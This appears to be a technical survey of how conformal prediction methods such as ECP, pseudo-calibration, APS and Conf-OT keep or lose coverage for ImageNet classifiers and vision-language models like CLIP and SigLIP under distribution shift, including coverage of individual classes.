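
Weighting by an estimated likelihood ratio, a standard correction for when only the mix of images changes, raised coverage to only 48% at severity 5. The paper's comparison of its own method with ECP is hard to trust. Its version of ECP covered 76% of images with Gaussian noise at severity 5, compared with 38% in the original ECP results. When the researchers also changed the class frequencies, ECP's coverage at severity 1 fell from 96.6% to 79.2%, the same as with no correction. ECP depends only on the cutoff and the images' entropy, so a different mix of classes shouldn't remove its effect entirely.

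### Calibrating on the classifier's own predictions

Pseudo-calibration treats the classifier's top answer on each unlabelled new image as the true label and computes a threshold from these pseudo-labels. Siahkali and colleagues analysed this method with their margin score, which is the classifier's raw output for a label minus its highest raw output for any other label.

Because the top label always has the best score, the resulting sets contain one label or none, apart from ties. Coverage therefore can't exceed the classifier's accuracy. With a 90% target, the sets average about 0.9 labels however severe the shift is.

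The coverage guarantee has three assumptions. Class frequencies stay the same, the images within each class move only a limited distance, and the margin can't change too quickly as an image changes. Then

coverage ≥ 1 − α − L − Λρ.

Here L is the ramp loss on ordinary images, which is 1 for a wrong answer and between 0 and 1 for a correct answer with a margin below 1. Λ is the largest rate at which the margin can change, and ρ is the average distance that images move, weighted by class. Since L is at least the error rate, the guaranteed coverage for a network with 76% accuracy and a 90% target is at most 66%, even before any shift.

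Siahkali and colleagues improve coverage by using the model's top answer as the pseudo-label only on images where its prediction has low entropy. On the rest, they use a label drawn at random from all the classes. Random labels usually score badly, which loosens the threshold. The researchers choose the entropy limit on labelled ordinary images and then apply it to the shifted ones. They prove that this source-tuned version never has lower coverage than plain pseudo-calibration.

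With 1,000 classes, assigning random labels to images over the entropy limit can make their prediction sets very large. Suppose 20% of the new images are over the limit and the threshold accepts every pseudo-label on the other 80%. To accept 90% of labels overall, the threshold must also accept half of the random ones. A random label is accepted only if it is in the image's prediction set, so the sets for those uncertain images must average 500 labels.

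The ImageNet results match this arithmetic well. Siahkali and colleagues tested ResNet-50 with a 90% target and averaged the results over noise, defocus blur and fog at all five severities. Source-tuned pseudo-calibration covered 99.2% of the images with 508 labels per set. ECP covered 82.4% with 45 labels per set, while recalibration on labelled images needed 145 labels per set. On ImageNet-R, the source-tuned method covered 97.2%, with sets they also describe as very large. They suggest drawing the random labels from a shorter list chosen by the classifier.

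### Budgets for a limited shift

A user can also set the threshold before seeing any new images by assuming a limit, or shift budget, on how far the scores will move. Robust validation defined this budget with an f-divergence. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* compares other ways to define it.

One option is an ∞-Wasserstein budget r, which assumes that the old distribution of scores can turn into the new one without any score moving by more than r. Adding r to the threshold then maintains coverage. A Lévy–Prokhorov budget is more flexible because it lets most scores move by up to ε and a small share ρ of them move anywhere. With a threshold t, coverage after the shift is at least the share of old scores below t − ε, minus ρ. The user can therefore take the threshold that covers 1 − α + ρ of the ordinary images and add ε.

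On ImageNet, ρ and ε can each take only small values before the prediction sets become too large to be useful. Suppose a THR cutoff of 0.05 covers 95% of ordinary images. With ρ = 0.05, setting ε to 0.02 lowers the cutoff to 0.03, and setting it to 0.05 lowers the cutoff to zero, so every set contains all 1,000 labels.

For a 90% target, the share ρ must stay below 0.10, because no threshold can cover more than 100% of ordinary images. ResNet-50's THR coverage fell by about 40 points on ImageNet-R. If ε were zero, ρ would have to be at least 0.40 to allow for that loss, and only the full list of labels could then guarantee 90% coverage. The loss of about nine points on ImageNet-V2 would require a ρ of at least about 0.09, which is close to the limit.

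If the shift exceeds the budget, guaranteed coverage falls. For example, it drops from 90% to 80% when ρ is 0.15 instead of the planned 0.05. Actual coverage may be higher, since real shifts rarely reduce coverage as much as a shift of their size could. Still, as the previous section noted, methods with a fixed budget lost some coverage as corruptions became more severe.

The same paper also uses a stricter criterion, which requires 90% coverage on nearly every draw of the calibration set instead of on average over all draws. For 95% confidence with 25,000 calibration images, its simplest formula raises the target coverage by only √(ln 20 / 50,000), or about 0.8 percentage points, so almost all of the extra labels in the prediction sets would come from the shift budget.

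### From corruptions to natural shifts

The methods rely on very different assumptions, and their ImageNet tests overlap only partly. The table uses ResNet-50 figures where available, with set sizes in brackets.

| Method | Main assumption | ImageNet results |
|---|---|---|
| QTC | Missed labels increase in step with low confidence | Much smaller gaps on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R |
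| ECP, quadratic | Entropy indicates how far to lower the cutoff | 91% (7.6) on ImageNet-V2, 72% (23.3) on ImageNet-R |
| EACP, quadratic | As for ECP, and lowering entropy improves the network | 91% (8.7) on ImageNet-V2, 80% (16.1) on ImageNet-R |
| Optimal transport, random labels | Two kinds of random label bracket the true label's score | 84% (266) on ImageNet-C at severity 5 |
| Source-tuned pseudo-calibration | Class frequencies stay the same and images move a limited distance | 99% (508) on three corruptions, 97% on ImageNet-R |
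| Shift budget | The shift is no larger than the user's guess | Coverage still falls as corruption gets worse |

Methods that restore coverage on corrupted images help less on other kinds of shift. The fairest comparison is between Gaussian noise at severity 3 and ImageNet-R, because ResNet-50's uncorrected THR coverage is 50% on both. Quadratic ECP raises coverage to 80% on the noisy images and 72% on ImageNet-R, and EACP raises it to 92% and 80%. Adaptation therefore helps more on the noisy images, as it did when Kasa and colleagues used ETA alone. On noise at severity 5, EACP raises coverage from 7% to 84%.

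ImageNet-R is one natural test set, probably with a shorter list of labels, so the exact difference could change under another protocol. Still, a user who had tested EACP only on corrupted photographs would have overestimated its coverage on ImageNet-R.

Some evidence suggests that the other corrections can help with natural shifts outside ImageNet. The optimal transport method raised coverage from 79.6% to between 85% and 88% on wildlife photographs from new camera locations. On CIFAR-10.1, a re-collected set of small photographs, source-tuned pseudo-calibration raised coverage from 66% to 92% against an 80% target, with sets averaging 2.3 of the ten possible labels. The larger sets on ImageNet may therefore result as much from its 1,000 classes as from the kind of shift.

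ECP raises ResNet-50's coverage on ImageNet-V2 from 81% to 91%, but part of that gain may come from making the sets larger on any test set. At the mildest brightness severity, where coverage was only two points short of the target, ECP adds six points. A simple control would be a fixed threshold that covers, say, 95% of ordinary images. If it reached the same coverage on ImageNet-V2 with sets of the same size, the entropy of the new images would have contributed little to the gain.

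## Coverage of self-supervised and vision-language models, 2024 to 2026

The networks in the earlier measurements were trained on images that people had labeled by class. Many newer vision models learn from images alone, or from images with captions, and researchers add ImageNet's classes afterwards. Two studies have measured these models' coverage on the shifted test sets. One concludes that APS does not violate its coverage guarantee, while the other finds that its coverage falls up to 25 percentage points below the guaranteed level.

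### How these models score a class

Self-supervised models learn from images without labels. DINO trains a network to match the output of a slowly updated copy of itself when the two receive different crops of the same image. DINOv2 applies a similar method to a much larger collection of images. VICReg trains a network to produce similar features for two altered versions of an image, with extra loss terms that stop the features from becoming constant or repeating one another. None of these models outputs class labels, so researchers usually freeze the network and train a small final layer, called a head, on labelled images. A softmax then converts the head's outputs into probabilities.

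Vision-language models need no head. CLIP, from OpenAI, turns images and text into vectors, and its training brings the vectors of matching images and captions together. To classify an image, a researcher writes a phrase such as "a photo of a marmot" for every class and compares its vector w_y with the image's vector v:

p(y) = exp(t · cos(v, w_y)) / Σ exp(t · cos(v, w_j)),

where t is a constant learned in training and the sum runs over all classes. This is zero-shot classification, since it takes no labelled examples of the classes. OpenCLIP is an open reimplementation of CLIP. SigLIP, from Google, replaces the softmax in training with a separate yes-or-no probability for each pair of image and text.

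The conformal step still needs labelled calibration images, even for a zero-shot model.

### Seventeen models with a trained head

Fillioux and colleagues tested 17 foundation models on ordinary images, then on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch, with three of the models in the main comparison. APS kept all or nearly all of its coverage by returning larger sets, while RAPS behaved much like THR. VICReg did worst. This is consistent with their finding that vision transformers are particularly well suited to conformal prediction, since VICReg's standard networks are convolutional. But VICReg also differs from DINOv2 in training method and amount of data, so the architecture, the training method or the amount of data could explain the result.

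The paper describes the models as adapted to ImageNet. This presumably means that the head was trained on the ordinary photographs, but some doubt remains because the shifted test sets are also versions of ImageNet. If the head was trained and calibrated on ordinary photographs, the experiment is close to Kasa and Taylor's. If the training data included sketches, however, the measured loss of coverage on sketches would be too small.

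In the same study, Fillioux and colleagues tried few-shot adaptation, which adjusts CLIP using a handful of labelled images per class, and report that it improves the prediction sets compared with zero-shot CLIP. It is less clear whether the improvement would hold under a shift, because they don't state which images they used to set the threshold for the few-shot results on shifted data.

The threshold for the few-shot results on ImageNet-A probably came from ImageNet-A itself. With THR, the average class deviation from 90% coverage is only 0.094, so coverage averaged over the classes must have been at least 80.6%. Zero-shot vision-language models calibrated on ordinary photographs reach only 29% to 45% coverage with THR on ImageNet-A, and a few labelled examples per class are unlikely to raise coverage that far. If the threshold did come from ImageNet-A, the few-shot results compare the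 quality of prediction sets after recalibration, like the RAPS experiment of 2020, and don't measure coverage under shift.

### Zero-shot models on natural shifts

Sharma and Dutta describe their protocol more clearly. They tested CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP at the same size (ViT-B/16, a base transformer with 16-pixel patches). They set thresholds on half of the ordinary validation images, applied them unchanged to the shifted sets, and averaged the results over ten random halves. For ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, they used 200 labels throughout. They computed the APS score as a running total of the class probabilities, without randomisation, after applying a softmax to SigLIP's outputs.

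The table gives APS coverage in percent, with average set size in brackets where the paper reports it.

| Test set | CLIP | OpenCLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 90 (11.5) | 90 (5.5) | 90 (5.0) |
| ImageNet-V2 | 88.8 (15.8) | 87.1 (7.4) | 87.7 (7.2) |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 86.1 (26.7) | 86.0 (14.1) | 86.4 (9.3) |
| ImageNet-R | 90.1 (5.9) | 87.5 (2.7) | 90.5 (2.7) |
| ImageNet-A | 81.7 | 64.9 | 73.9 |

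Coverage on sketches is almost the same for all three models, but on ImageNet-A it differs by 17 points. The paper describes OpenCLIP as the most robust of the three on ImageNet-R, although OpenCLIP ranks last there in the paper's own figures.

THR does much worse, with 77% to 84% on sketches and 29% to 45% on ImageNet-A. Averaged over the three models and four test sets, THR covers 69.8% with 2.0 labels per set, RAPS 81.8% with 4.3, and APS 84.2% with 9.6. (The set sizes mix 200-label and 1,000-label tests.)

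RAPS is much closer to APS than to THR here, which is the opposite of what Fillioux and colleagues found. The strength of the penalty could account for this. Sharma and Dutta varied it on ImageNet-Sketch:

| Model | APS | RAPS, λ = 0.001 | RAPS, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 86.2% (26.7) | 84.9% (17.2) | 81.3% (8.4) |
| OpenCLIP | 86.2% (14.3) | 85.3% (9.0) | 83.0% (5.1) |
| SigLIP | 86.6% (9.4) | 86.3% (6.8) | 85.1% (4.0) |

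With SigLIP, the stronger penalty removes more than half of the labels and lowers coverage by 1.5 points, while with CLIP it lowers coverage by five points. Depending on λ, RAPS can be nearly the same as APS or much stricter, so a comparison of scores under shift is hard to interpret if it doesn't give λ.

CLIP's APS sets are two to three times as large as SigLIP's. CLIP's lower accuracy does not fully explain the difference, which remains on correctly classified photographs (7.25 labels for CLIP, 3.18 for OpenCLIP and 2.86 for SigLIP). CLIP's softmax is flatter, with an average entropy of 1.27 on ordinary images, compared with around 0.7 for the other two.

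The wording of the class prompts doesn't explain the difference between the models either. CLIP and OpenCLIP used 80 phrases per class and SigLIP used one. When all three used the same single phrase, CLIP's sets on sketches grew from 26.8 labels to 29.2 and SigLIP's barely changed. Coverage stayed at about 86% for each model.

### Sigmoid scores and longer label lists

Without the extra softmax, SigLIP's APS sets average 568 labels on ordinary photographs, 721 on ImageNet-V2 and 940 on ImageNet-Sketch. APS relies on the outputs adding up to 1, but SigLIP produces a separate yes-or-no probability (a sigmoid) for each label, and these can add up to much more or much less than 1.

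Suppose calibration gives an APS threshold of 0.60. On a clear photograph, SigLIP gives 0.50 to marmot, 0.20 to fox squirrel and almost nothing to the rest. The running total passes 0.60 at the second label, so the set contains only marmot. On a rough sketch that matches no label well, SigLIP gives 0.15 to marmot, 0.05 to fox squirrel and 0.0001 to each of the other 998 labels. All 1,000 outputs add up to only 0.30, so the total never reaches the threshold and every label goes into the set.

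With SigLIP's sigmoid outputs, APS keeps its coverage guarantee on ordinary photographs, but its high coverage under shift is misleading because the sets contain almost every label. On ImageNet-Sketch, it reaches 98.8% coverage with sets of about 940 of the 1,000 labels. Passing the raw outputs through a softmax instead shrinks the average set on ordinary photographs from 568 labels to 5. Unlike APS, THR does not add outputs together, so it works with sigmoids unchanged.

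APS also benefits from summing probabilities when a user adds classes after calibration, which is possible with a zero-shot model because its list of classes is just text. Sharma and Dutta calibrated on smaller lists of classes, then expanded each list to all 1,000 without changing the images. When they added 750 classes, THR coverage fell from 90% to about 78–80%, while APS coverage fell by 0.2 to 3.7 points.

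New labels receive some of the softmax probability, which can push the true label's probability below the THR cutoff. The APS score hardly changes as long as the new labels rank below the true one. This directly measures the label-space problem with ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A.

### Stronger corruption and larger models

For corruption, Sharma and Dutta used 5,000 images with Gaussian noise, JPEG compression and motion blur. These are APS coverages, averaged over the three corruptions:

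| Model | Severity 1 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 90.5% | 86.6% |
| OpenCLIP | 88.4% | 75.6% |
| SigLIP | 88.5% | 70.0% |

SigLIP performs as well as CLIP on sketches but much worse under heavy corruption. With the strongest Gaussian noise, its sets contain the true label for only 53% of images, and the average APS set for the three models has between 146 and 271 labels. In Kasa and Taylor's results, APS usually made up for corruption by enlarging its sets. SigLIP's sets also grow, but not enough to maintain coverage. The averages are not enough to determine whether the misses are confident errors or true labels ranked very low.

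CLIP has the highest coverage of the three on both corruption and ImageNet-A, and the flattest softmax. Its sets include more labels than clean photographs appear to need, and these extra labels seem to help maintain coverage when the images shift.

Larger models help on ImageNet-A. The next table follows each family through three sizes and gives APS coverage, with accuracy in brackets.

| Family | Base | Large | Largest |
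|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 82% (50%) | 86% (71%) | 87% (77%) |
| OpenCLIP | 65% (38%) | 73% (54%) | 74% (59%) |
| SigLIP | 74% (44%) | 82% (61%) | 88% (80%) |

Accuracy is related to coverage within a model family, but it predicts coverage poorly across families. The largest OpenCLIP model is more accurate than the smallest CLIP model, yet its coverage is eight percentage points lower.

Sharma and Dutta relate the loss of coverage to the rise in the true label's median APS score from ordinary photographs to ImageNet-A. Among these nine models, the larger the increase, the lower the coverage, without exception. Coverage depends only on where the true label's scores fall, so the correlation describes the failure more than it explains it. Measuring the increase also requires labels.

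On sketches, model size changes coverage very little. From the smallest CLIP model to the largest, accuracy rises from 48% to 61% and the prediction sets shrink from 26.7 labels to 15.2, but coverage falls only from 86% to 85%. Kasa and Taylor saw the same pattern with THR on ImageNet-V2.

### Why coverage on sketches is higher than in 2022

Yilmaz and Heckel measured 64% coverage for APS on ImageNet-Sketch with older convolutional networks, 22 points lower than with the vision-language models. The gap is larger for THR, whose coverage is 38% with the older networks and 77% to 84% with the vision-language models.

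The likely explanation is that CLIP and related models lose less accuracy than ResNet-50 when the test images are sketches instead of photographs. CLIP's accuracy falls by 19 points and SigLIP's by only 9, to 66.3%. Accuracy on photographs can't be the explanation, because zero-shot CLIP classifies 67.5% of ordinary ImageNet correctly, compared with 76.1% for ResNet-50.

Higher accuracy explains only part of the vision-language models' higher coverage on sketches. Their APS sets contain the true label for 97% to 99% of the sketches they classify correctly and 65% to 75% of those they misclassify. At those rates, even a model that misclassified every sketch would have at least 65% coverage, about what the older networks achieved across all sketches. So the newer models must also include the true label more often than the older networks do when their top prediction is wrong.

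The same figures show why three models with different accuracies all have 86% coverage. Combined with each model's accuracy, they imply that the prediction sets contain the correct label for about 75% of the images CLIP misclassifies and about 65% of those SigLIP misclassifies. SigLIP's lower rate offsets its higher accuracy.

That difference probably comes from the shape of the softmax, but shape can't explain the improvement since 2022. SigLIP's APS sets on ordinary photographs are smaller than those of Kasa and Taylor's ResNet-50 (5.0 labels against 9.1), so its coverage on sketches isn't the result of starting with larger sets. A long tail of small probabilities doesn't raise THR's coverage, yet THR improved even more than APS.

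Architecture is a stronger alternative explanation, because the 64% comes from convolutional networks and all the vision-language models here are transformers. There is no matching sketch result for a transformer trained on labelled images, but there are results for the other test sets. The next table compares APS coverage for Kasa and Taylor's networks with Sharma and Dutta's three base models.

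| Test set | ResNets | Transformers trained on labels | Vision-language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 86% | 87–90% | 87–89% |
| ImageNet-R | 71–72% | 78–85% | 88–91% |
| ImageNet-A | 20–40% | 67–83% | 65–82% |

Small differences on the 200-class sets mean little because the two studies scored those sets differently. The vision-language models have a visible advantage on renditions but not on either set of photographs. On ImageNet-R, the transformers trained on labels have about half of the vision-language models' lead over the ResNets. If sketches behave like renditions, the 22-point difference has at least two causes.

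The advantage appears on drawings and disappears on photographs, which suggests that it comes from the training data. These models learned from hundreds of millions or billions of captioned web images, which must include many drawings, whereas ImageNet is meant to contain only photographs. A sketch of a marmot is a much smaller shift for a model that has seen sketches captioned "marmot" than for one trained on ImageNet.

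The overlap could be more literal than that. Wang and colleagues found their sketches through Google Images, and ImageNet-R came mainly from Flickr, so some of the actual test files may be in the training data. Sharma and Dutta didn't measure this. They did compare six models of the same size trained on different collections:

| Model | Training collection | Accuracy, Sketch | APS coverage, Sketch | APS coverage, ImageNet-A |
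|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | OpenAI, 400 million images | 48.3% | 86.2% | 82.0% |
| OpenCLIP | LAION-2B | 56.1% | 86.2% | 64.5% |
| SigLIP | WebLI | 66.3% | 86.6% | 74.1% |
| MetaCLIP | Common Crawl, 2.5 billion | 60.2% | 86.2% | 82.8% |
| DataComp | DataComp-1B | 60.5% | 85.4% | 75.1% |
| DFN | DFN-2B | 61.4% | 84.3% | 69.6% |

Coverage on sketches stays within about two points across collections that different teams gathered and filtered in different ways. A few leaked files in one collection can't explain this consistency. But all six collections come from the web, so none of them can serve as a control in which the model has seen no sketches, or even none of these particular sketches.

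Leaked files wouldn't necessarily raise coverage, either. Ordinary ImageNet photographs are on the web too, and memorising them would make the threshold too strict, just as overfitting would. The effect on coverage depends on whether the model has seen more of the test images than of the calibration images.

A fair test would be to train the same model on two reduced collections, one without near-copies of the test sketches and one without drawings of any kind. If coverage fell only for the model trained without drawings, familiarity with the style would explain the original model's coverage on the sketches. A guess about how much style and near-copies each contribute would be hard to justify from the coverage tables alone, so that question is better left open.

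### How robust APS is

The abstract of the March 2026 version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* says that APS "does not violate the marginal coverage guarantees" in several challenging scenarios. The guarantee doesn't apply under shift, but as a claim about measured coverage, the statement is true for CLIP and SigLIP on ImageNet-R. It is slightly wrong on ImageNet-V2, where even CLIP's coverage of 88.8% is more than three standard deviations below the target. Coverage is about four points too low on sketches, and on ImageNet-A it is 2 to 25 points too low for every model that Sharma and Dutta tested.

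The filter used to build ImageNet-A makes the result on that dataset a poor predictor of coverage on other shifts, but it does not explain SigLIP's 53% coverage under heavy noise. The weaker claim that APS loses less coverage than THR on the same model has held in every natural-shift comparison so far, though APS's prediction sets contain several times as many labels as THR's.

Where the shortfall is small, a slightly higher coverage target removes it. A threshold calibrated on sketches covers about 93% of ordinary photographs for all three models, so a user aiming for 93% instead of 90% on photographs would have got roughly 90% on sketches. With a 95% target, coverage on sketches is 92.5% to 92.8%, and CLIP's sets grow to 49 labels. To choose the right target, the user would have to know in advance that the new images were about as hard as these sketches.

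With APS, unlike with THR, a large set is some indication that the true label may be missing. On sketches, APS sets of more than 100 labels contain the true label only 59% to 85% of the time. If a user acts only on sets of one to five labels and passes the rest to a person, coverage on the retained sketches is 88% for CLIP and 90% for the other two models. This rule would retain 47% of the sketches for CLIP and 74% for SigLIP. Ranking the images by the model's top probability works about as well, so the conformal sets are more a convenience than a source of extra information.

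A correction designed for zero-shot models does better on this test set. *Conformal Prediction for Zero Shot Models* (2025) introduced Conf-OT, which adjusts the scores of the calibration images and the unlabelled new images together so that each class's total weight matches its frequency in the calibration set. When Sharma and Dutta applied it to sketches, APS coverage rose from 86% to between 89% and 90% for all three models. The sets hardly changed size (from 26.7 to 27.9 labels for CLIP and from 9.4 to 9.2 for SigLIP).

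That is a much better trade-off than the entropy corrections offered on ImageNet-R, but the test favours Conf-OT. ImageNet-Sketch has 50 images in every class, like the ordinary validation set, so the class frequencies that Conf-OT assumes are correct. If most of a user's sketches were of dogs, the same adjustment would shift weight towards classes that rarely appear.

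## Coverage of individual classes under shift, 2026

With APS, the vision-language models CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP each covered about 86% of ImageNet-Sketch, four points below the 90% target. This figure is an average, and the misses may be concentrated in a few classes. Suppose a test set has seven classes, including marmots, with 50 sketches each. If the prediction sets contain the true label for every sketch in the other six classes but for no sketch of a marmot, marginal coverage is 6/7, or about 86%, while coverage for marmots is zero.

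ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so if one class drops from 90% coverage to zero, marginal coverage falls by only 0.09 percentage points and the failure is easy to miss. Sharma and Dutta therefore measured the three models' coverage separately for each class, with thresholds set on ordinary photographs. On ImageNet-Sketch, each model had at least one class with zero coverage.

### A threshold for each class

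Class-wise calibration, also called Mondrian calibration, gives each label its own threshold, whereas ordinary split conformal prediction uses one threshold for all labels. The threshold q_c for class c is the ⌈(n_c + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score among the n_c calibration images whose true label is c. A new image's set includes label c if that label's score is at or below q_c, so the same set can include mink with a score of 0.93 and leave out marmot with a score of 0.90.

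If the new images of a class are exchangeable with its calibration images, the class has at least 90% coverage on average over calibration sets. This holds however the class frequencies change, because each class's threshold depends only on images of that class.

The drawback is that each threshold is computed from very few images. Half of the ImageNet validation set contains about 25 images per class, so the threshold is the 24th smallest of 25 scores. By the Beta formula, a class then has 92% coverage on average, with a standard deviation of about five percentage points. If a class has fewer than nine images, the required rank is larger than the number of scores, so the label must be included in every set.

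On ordinary photographs, class-wise calibration raised the coverage of the worst class from about 20% to between 52% and 55%. Most of the remaining shortfall is probably due to noise.

### How low the worst class can fall by chance

The lowest measured coverage among 1,000 classes is misleading, because chance alone will make some classes look poorly covered. Suppose a predictor covers every class at exactly 90%, and a researcher tests it on 50 images per class. The average class will have five misses, but about one class in 1,000 will have 13 or more, so the worst class will typically appear to have about 74% coverage.

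Sharma and Dutta simulated this effect to get a noise band. For each class, they drew the number of covered images from a binomial distribution with a 90% success rate, then recorded the lowest coverage of any class. They repeated this 10,000 times and used the 2.5th percentile of those minimums as a floor. With 50 images per class, the floor is about 70%.

The next table compares the three models' APS results on ImageNet-Sketch with those expected under a binomial distribution if every class had 90% coverage. Measured ranges show the lowest and highest values across the models.

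| Measure | Expected by chance | Measured on ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Classes below 90% | 38% | 41–44% |
| 10th percentile of class coverage | 84% | 65–69% |
| 5th percentile of class coverage | 82% | 52–57% |
| Classes below the 70% floor | 0.002% | 10–12% |
| Worst class | about 74% | 0% |

The share of classes below 90% coverage is almost useless as a warning, since chance alone would produce most of it. The share below 70% is much more informative, because the three models had between 100 and 120 such classes out of 1,000, and the number expected by chance is 0.02. The general loss of coverage on sketches doesn't explain this either. If every class had 86% coverage, only about one in 1,000 would fall below 70%.

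A mundane problem, such as an ambiguous class name or a batch of wrong search results, could explain zero coverage in one class, but it is less likely to explain low coverage in more than 100.

The same reasoning makes the class-wise results on ordinary photographs look better. With 25 images to set each class's threshold and 25 to test it, about one class in 1,000 would have coverage of 56% or lower even if the predictor were valid. The measured 52% to 55% is close to that. The 20% measured with a single threshold is far too low to be noise, so coverage was already uneven across classes before the shift.

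### Which classes lose coverage

A class's coverage on sketches is strongly correlated with the model's accuracy on those sketches. The rank correlation was 0.68 to 0.72, where 1 means that coverage and accuracy put the classes in the same order and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. Some correlation is expected, because both figures come from the same 50 sketches per class and the prediction sets nearly always include the model's top answer when it is correct.

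Low accuracy alone can't reduce a class's coverage to zero, however. Over all classes, the sets contain the true label for 65% to 75% of misclassified sketches. If that rate were the same in every class, a class with no correct top predictions would still have at least 65% coverage, so the errors in the failing classes must be worse than average. The true label's median rank was between 5 and 9 in those classes, compared with 1 in the classes that kept their coverage. An APS set excludes even a true label ranked fifth if a wrong label has nearly all the probability.

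Sharma and Dutta tested whether four statistics from ordinary photographs could identify these classes before any sketches arrive: each class's coverage, accuracy, average confidence and average probability for the true label. The statistics' correlations with coverage on sketches were only 0.06 to 0.19. Noise in the class-level measurements lowers these correlations, but probably not by enough to hide a strong relationship. Sharma and Dutta tested each statistic separately, so a model that combined several might do better.

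Changing the model doesn't remove the problem, though it partly changes which classes are affected, since the models shared only about 30% of their worst classes. Larger models were more accurate on sketches, but the share of classes below the coverage floor stayed between 10% and 13%. The largest SigLIP model classified 72.8% of sketches correctly and still had 11% of classes below the floor. With CLIP, RAPS, which produces smaller sets, left 20% of classes below the floor, compared with 12% for APS.

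### Milder results on ImageNet-R

On ImageNet-R, the simulation put the floor higher, at about 79%, because there is less noise with about 150 images per class. Even so, only 1% to 7% of classes had coverage below it. Marginal coverage was also close to 90%.

The models had only ImageNet-R's 200 fairly distinct labels to choose from, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that paintings and toys are easier than sketches. Calculating class coverage on ImageNet-Sketch for the same 200 classes, with only those labels available, would be a fairer comparison.

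Two datasets outside ImageNet help separate the effect of the shift from existing differences between classes. On Stanford Cars, which has 196 car models, CLIP had 90% marginal coverage without any shift, but its worst class had only 18%, against a floor of 56%. On Food-101, the worst class was close to the floor for all three models. When Sharma and Dutta blurred the images, SigLIP's marginal coverage fell only to 88%, but 18% of its classes dropped below a floor of 83%. CLIP had only 1% of classes below it. A shift can therefore make class coverage uneven where it was fairly even before, but not for every model.

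Sharma and Dutta also cite Kasa and Taylor (2023) as showing the same pattern on ImageNet variants, with marginal coverage holding while individual classes fail. They describe it as a study of ViT and ConvNeXt classifiers, but it tested ResNets, ViTs and DeiTs, and no ConvNeXt. The study supports their claim only in part, because its main finding on the ImageNet variants was that marginal coverage itself failed.

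The study's clearest class-level evidence comes from PlantNet-300k, a collection of plant photographs in which 80% of the classes account for only 11% of the images. There was no deliberate shift, and marginal coverage was 90%, yet between 43% and 74% of classes fell below 90%. Those percentages are inflated because many classes have so few test images that a single miss puts them below the target. But average coverage over the classes was only 46% to 74%, which is much too low to be noise. The study is therefore further evidence that coverage can be poor for some classes even when marginal coverage is good, but it doesn't confirm the ImageNet-Sketch result on another kind of model.

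### Repairs without labelled sketches

Class-wise thresholds set on ordinary photographs don't transfer to sketches. Their rank correlation with the thresholds the sketches required was only 0.09 to 0.20, and about 55% of classes needed a looser threshold. The table gives CLIP's APS results for class-wise thresholds and other repairs. Clustered conformal prediction groups classes with similar scores and gives each group one threshold, so each threshold is estimated from more images.

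| Method | Data from the sketches | Marginal coverage | Worst class | Set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | none | 86% | 0% | 26.7 |
| Class-wise thresholds from photographs | none | 87% | 0% | 45.3 |
| Clustered thresholds from photographs | none | 83% | 0% | 29.6 |
| Conf-OT | unlabelled sketches | 90% | 0% | 27.9 |
| Class-wise thresholds from sketches | labelled sketches | 91% | 75% | 39.2 |

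Setting class-wise thresholds from pseudo-labels, which treat the model's top predictions on the sketches as true labels, reduced marginal coverage to between 61% and 71% and left 36% to 57% of classes below the floor. The pseudo-labels are least reliable in the classes whose thresholds need the most correction.

A much higher coverage target doesn't solve the problem either, and it produces very large prediction sets. With a target of 99.9%, coverage of CLIP's worst class reached only 31%, and the average set contained 453 labels.

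Conf-OT, from *Conformal Prediction for Zero Shot Models*, adjusts the model's outputs before calibration:

1. Put the raw outputs for all calibration and test images in one grid, with a row for each class and a column for each image, and take the exponential of every entry to make it positive.
2. Count how often each class occurs among the calibration labels.
3. Rescale each row so that its total matches the frequency of that class.
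4. Rescale each column so that every image has the same total. This disturbs the row totals, so repeat steps 3 and 4. Three rounds are enough in practice.
5. Make each column add up to 1 and use the results as new probabilities. Calculate a threshold from the calibration images and build the test sets in the usual way.

Suppose there are two equally common classes, marmot and mink, and two images with marmot probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The marmot probabilities add up to 1.5 and the mink probabilities to 0.5. Rescaling each class's probabilities to add up to 1, and then each image's, changes the marmot probabilities to 0.75 and 0.33. The model was predicting marmot too often, and the adjustment changes the prediction for the less certain image to mink.

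In mathematical terms, steps 3 and 4 look for the grid Q that maximises

Σ Q_ki S_ki + ε H(Q),

where S_ki is the raw output for class k on image i, and Q must have the required row and column totals. The first term rewards giving each image to classes with high outputs. H is the entropy of the grid, which keeps the assignments from becoming too sharp, and ε sets its weight. This is an optimal transport problem, which gives the method its name.

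Conf-OT assumes that the calibration and test images come from the same new source. *Conformal Prediction for Zero Shot Models* reports that, with labelled sketches for calibration and other sketches for testing, Conf-OT reduced the average size of CLIP's APS sets from 37.4 labels to 25.3 at 90% coverage. The average gap between a class's coverage and 90% fell from 9.0 percentage points to 7.6. Chance alone would produce a gap of about 4.9 points.

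Sharma and Dutta instead calibrated on photographs and tested on sketches, so Conf-OT's coverage guarantee didn't apply. The method restored nearly all of the marginal coverage and reduced the average amount by which CLIP's classes fell short of 90% coverage from 6.8 points to 3.7. But the worst class's coverage stayed at zero for every model. Other settings raised it to 2% at most, and the original Conf-OT code also gave zero.

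A likely reason is that Conf-OT controls only the total probability each class receives across all images. The marmot class can have the right total even if most of it comes from sketches of minks.

### The cost of labelling every class

Class-wise calibration on labelled sketches raises the worst class's coverage well above zero, but it needs labelled sketches for all 1,000 classes. Sharma and Dutta varied the number of sketches per class. With five or fewer, every set contained all 1,000 labels. The worst class had 41% to 46% coverage with 10 sketches per class and 50% to 55% with 15. The sets in these two cases averaged between 33 and 74 labels.

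The slow improvement is expected of a valid method. With ten labels, the threshold is the largest of ten scores. The chance that all ten fall in the lower half of the class's score distribution is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in 1,000. Among 1,000 classes, about one should therefore have true coverage below 50%, even though the method gives each class at least 90% coverage on average over different draws of labels.

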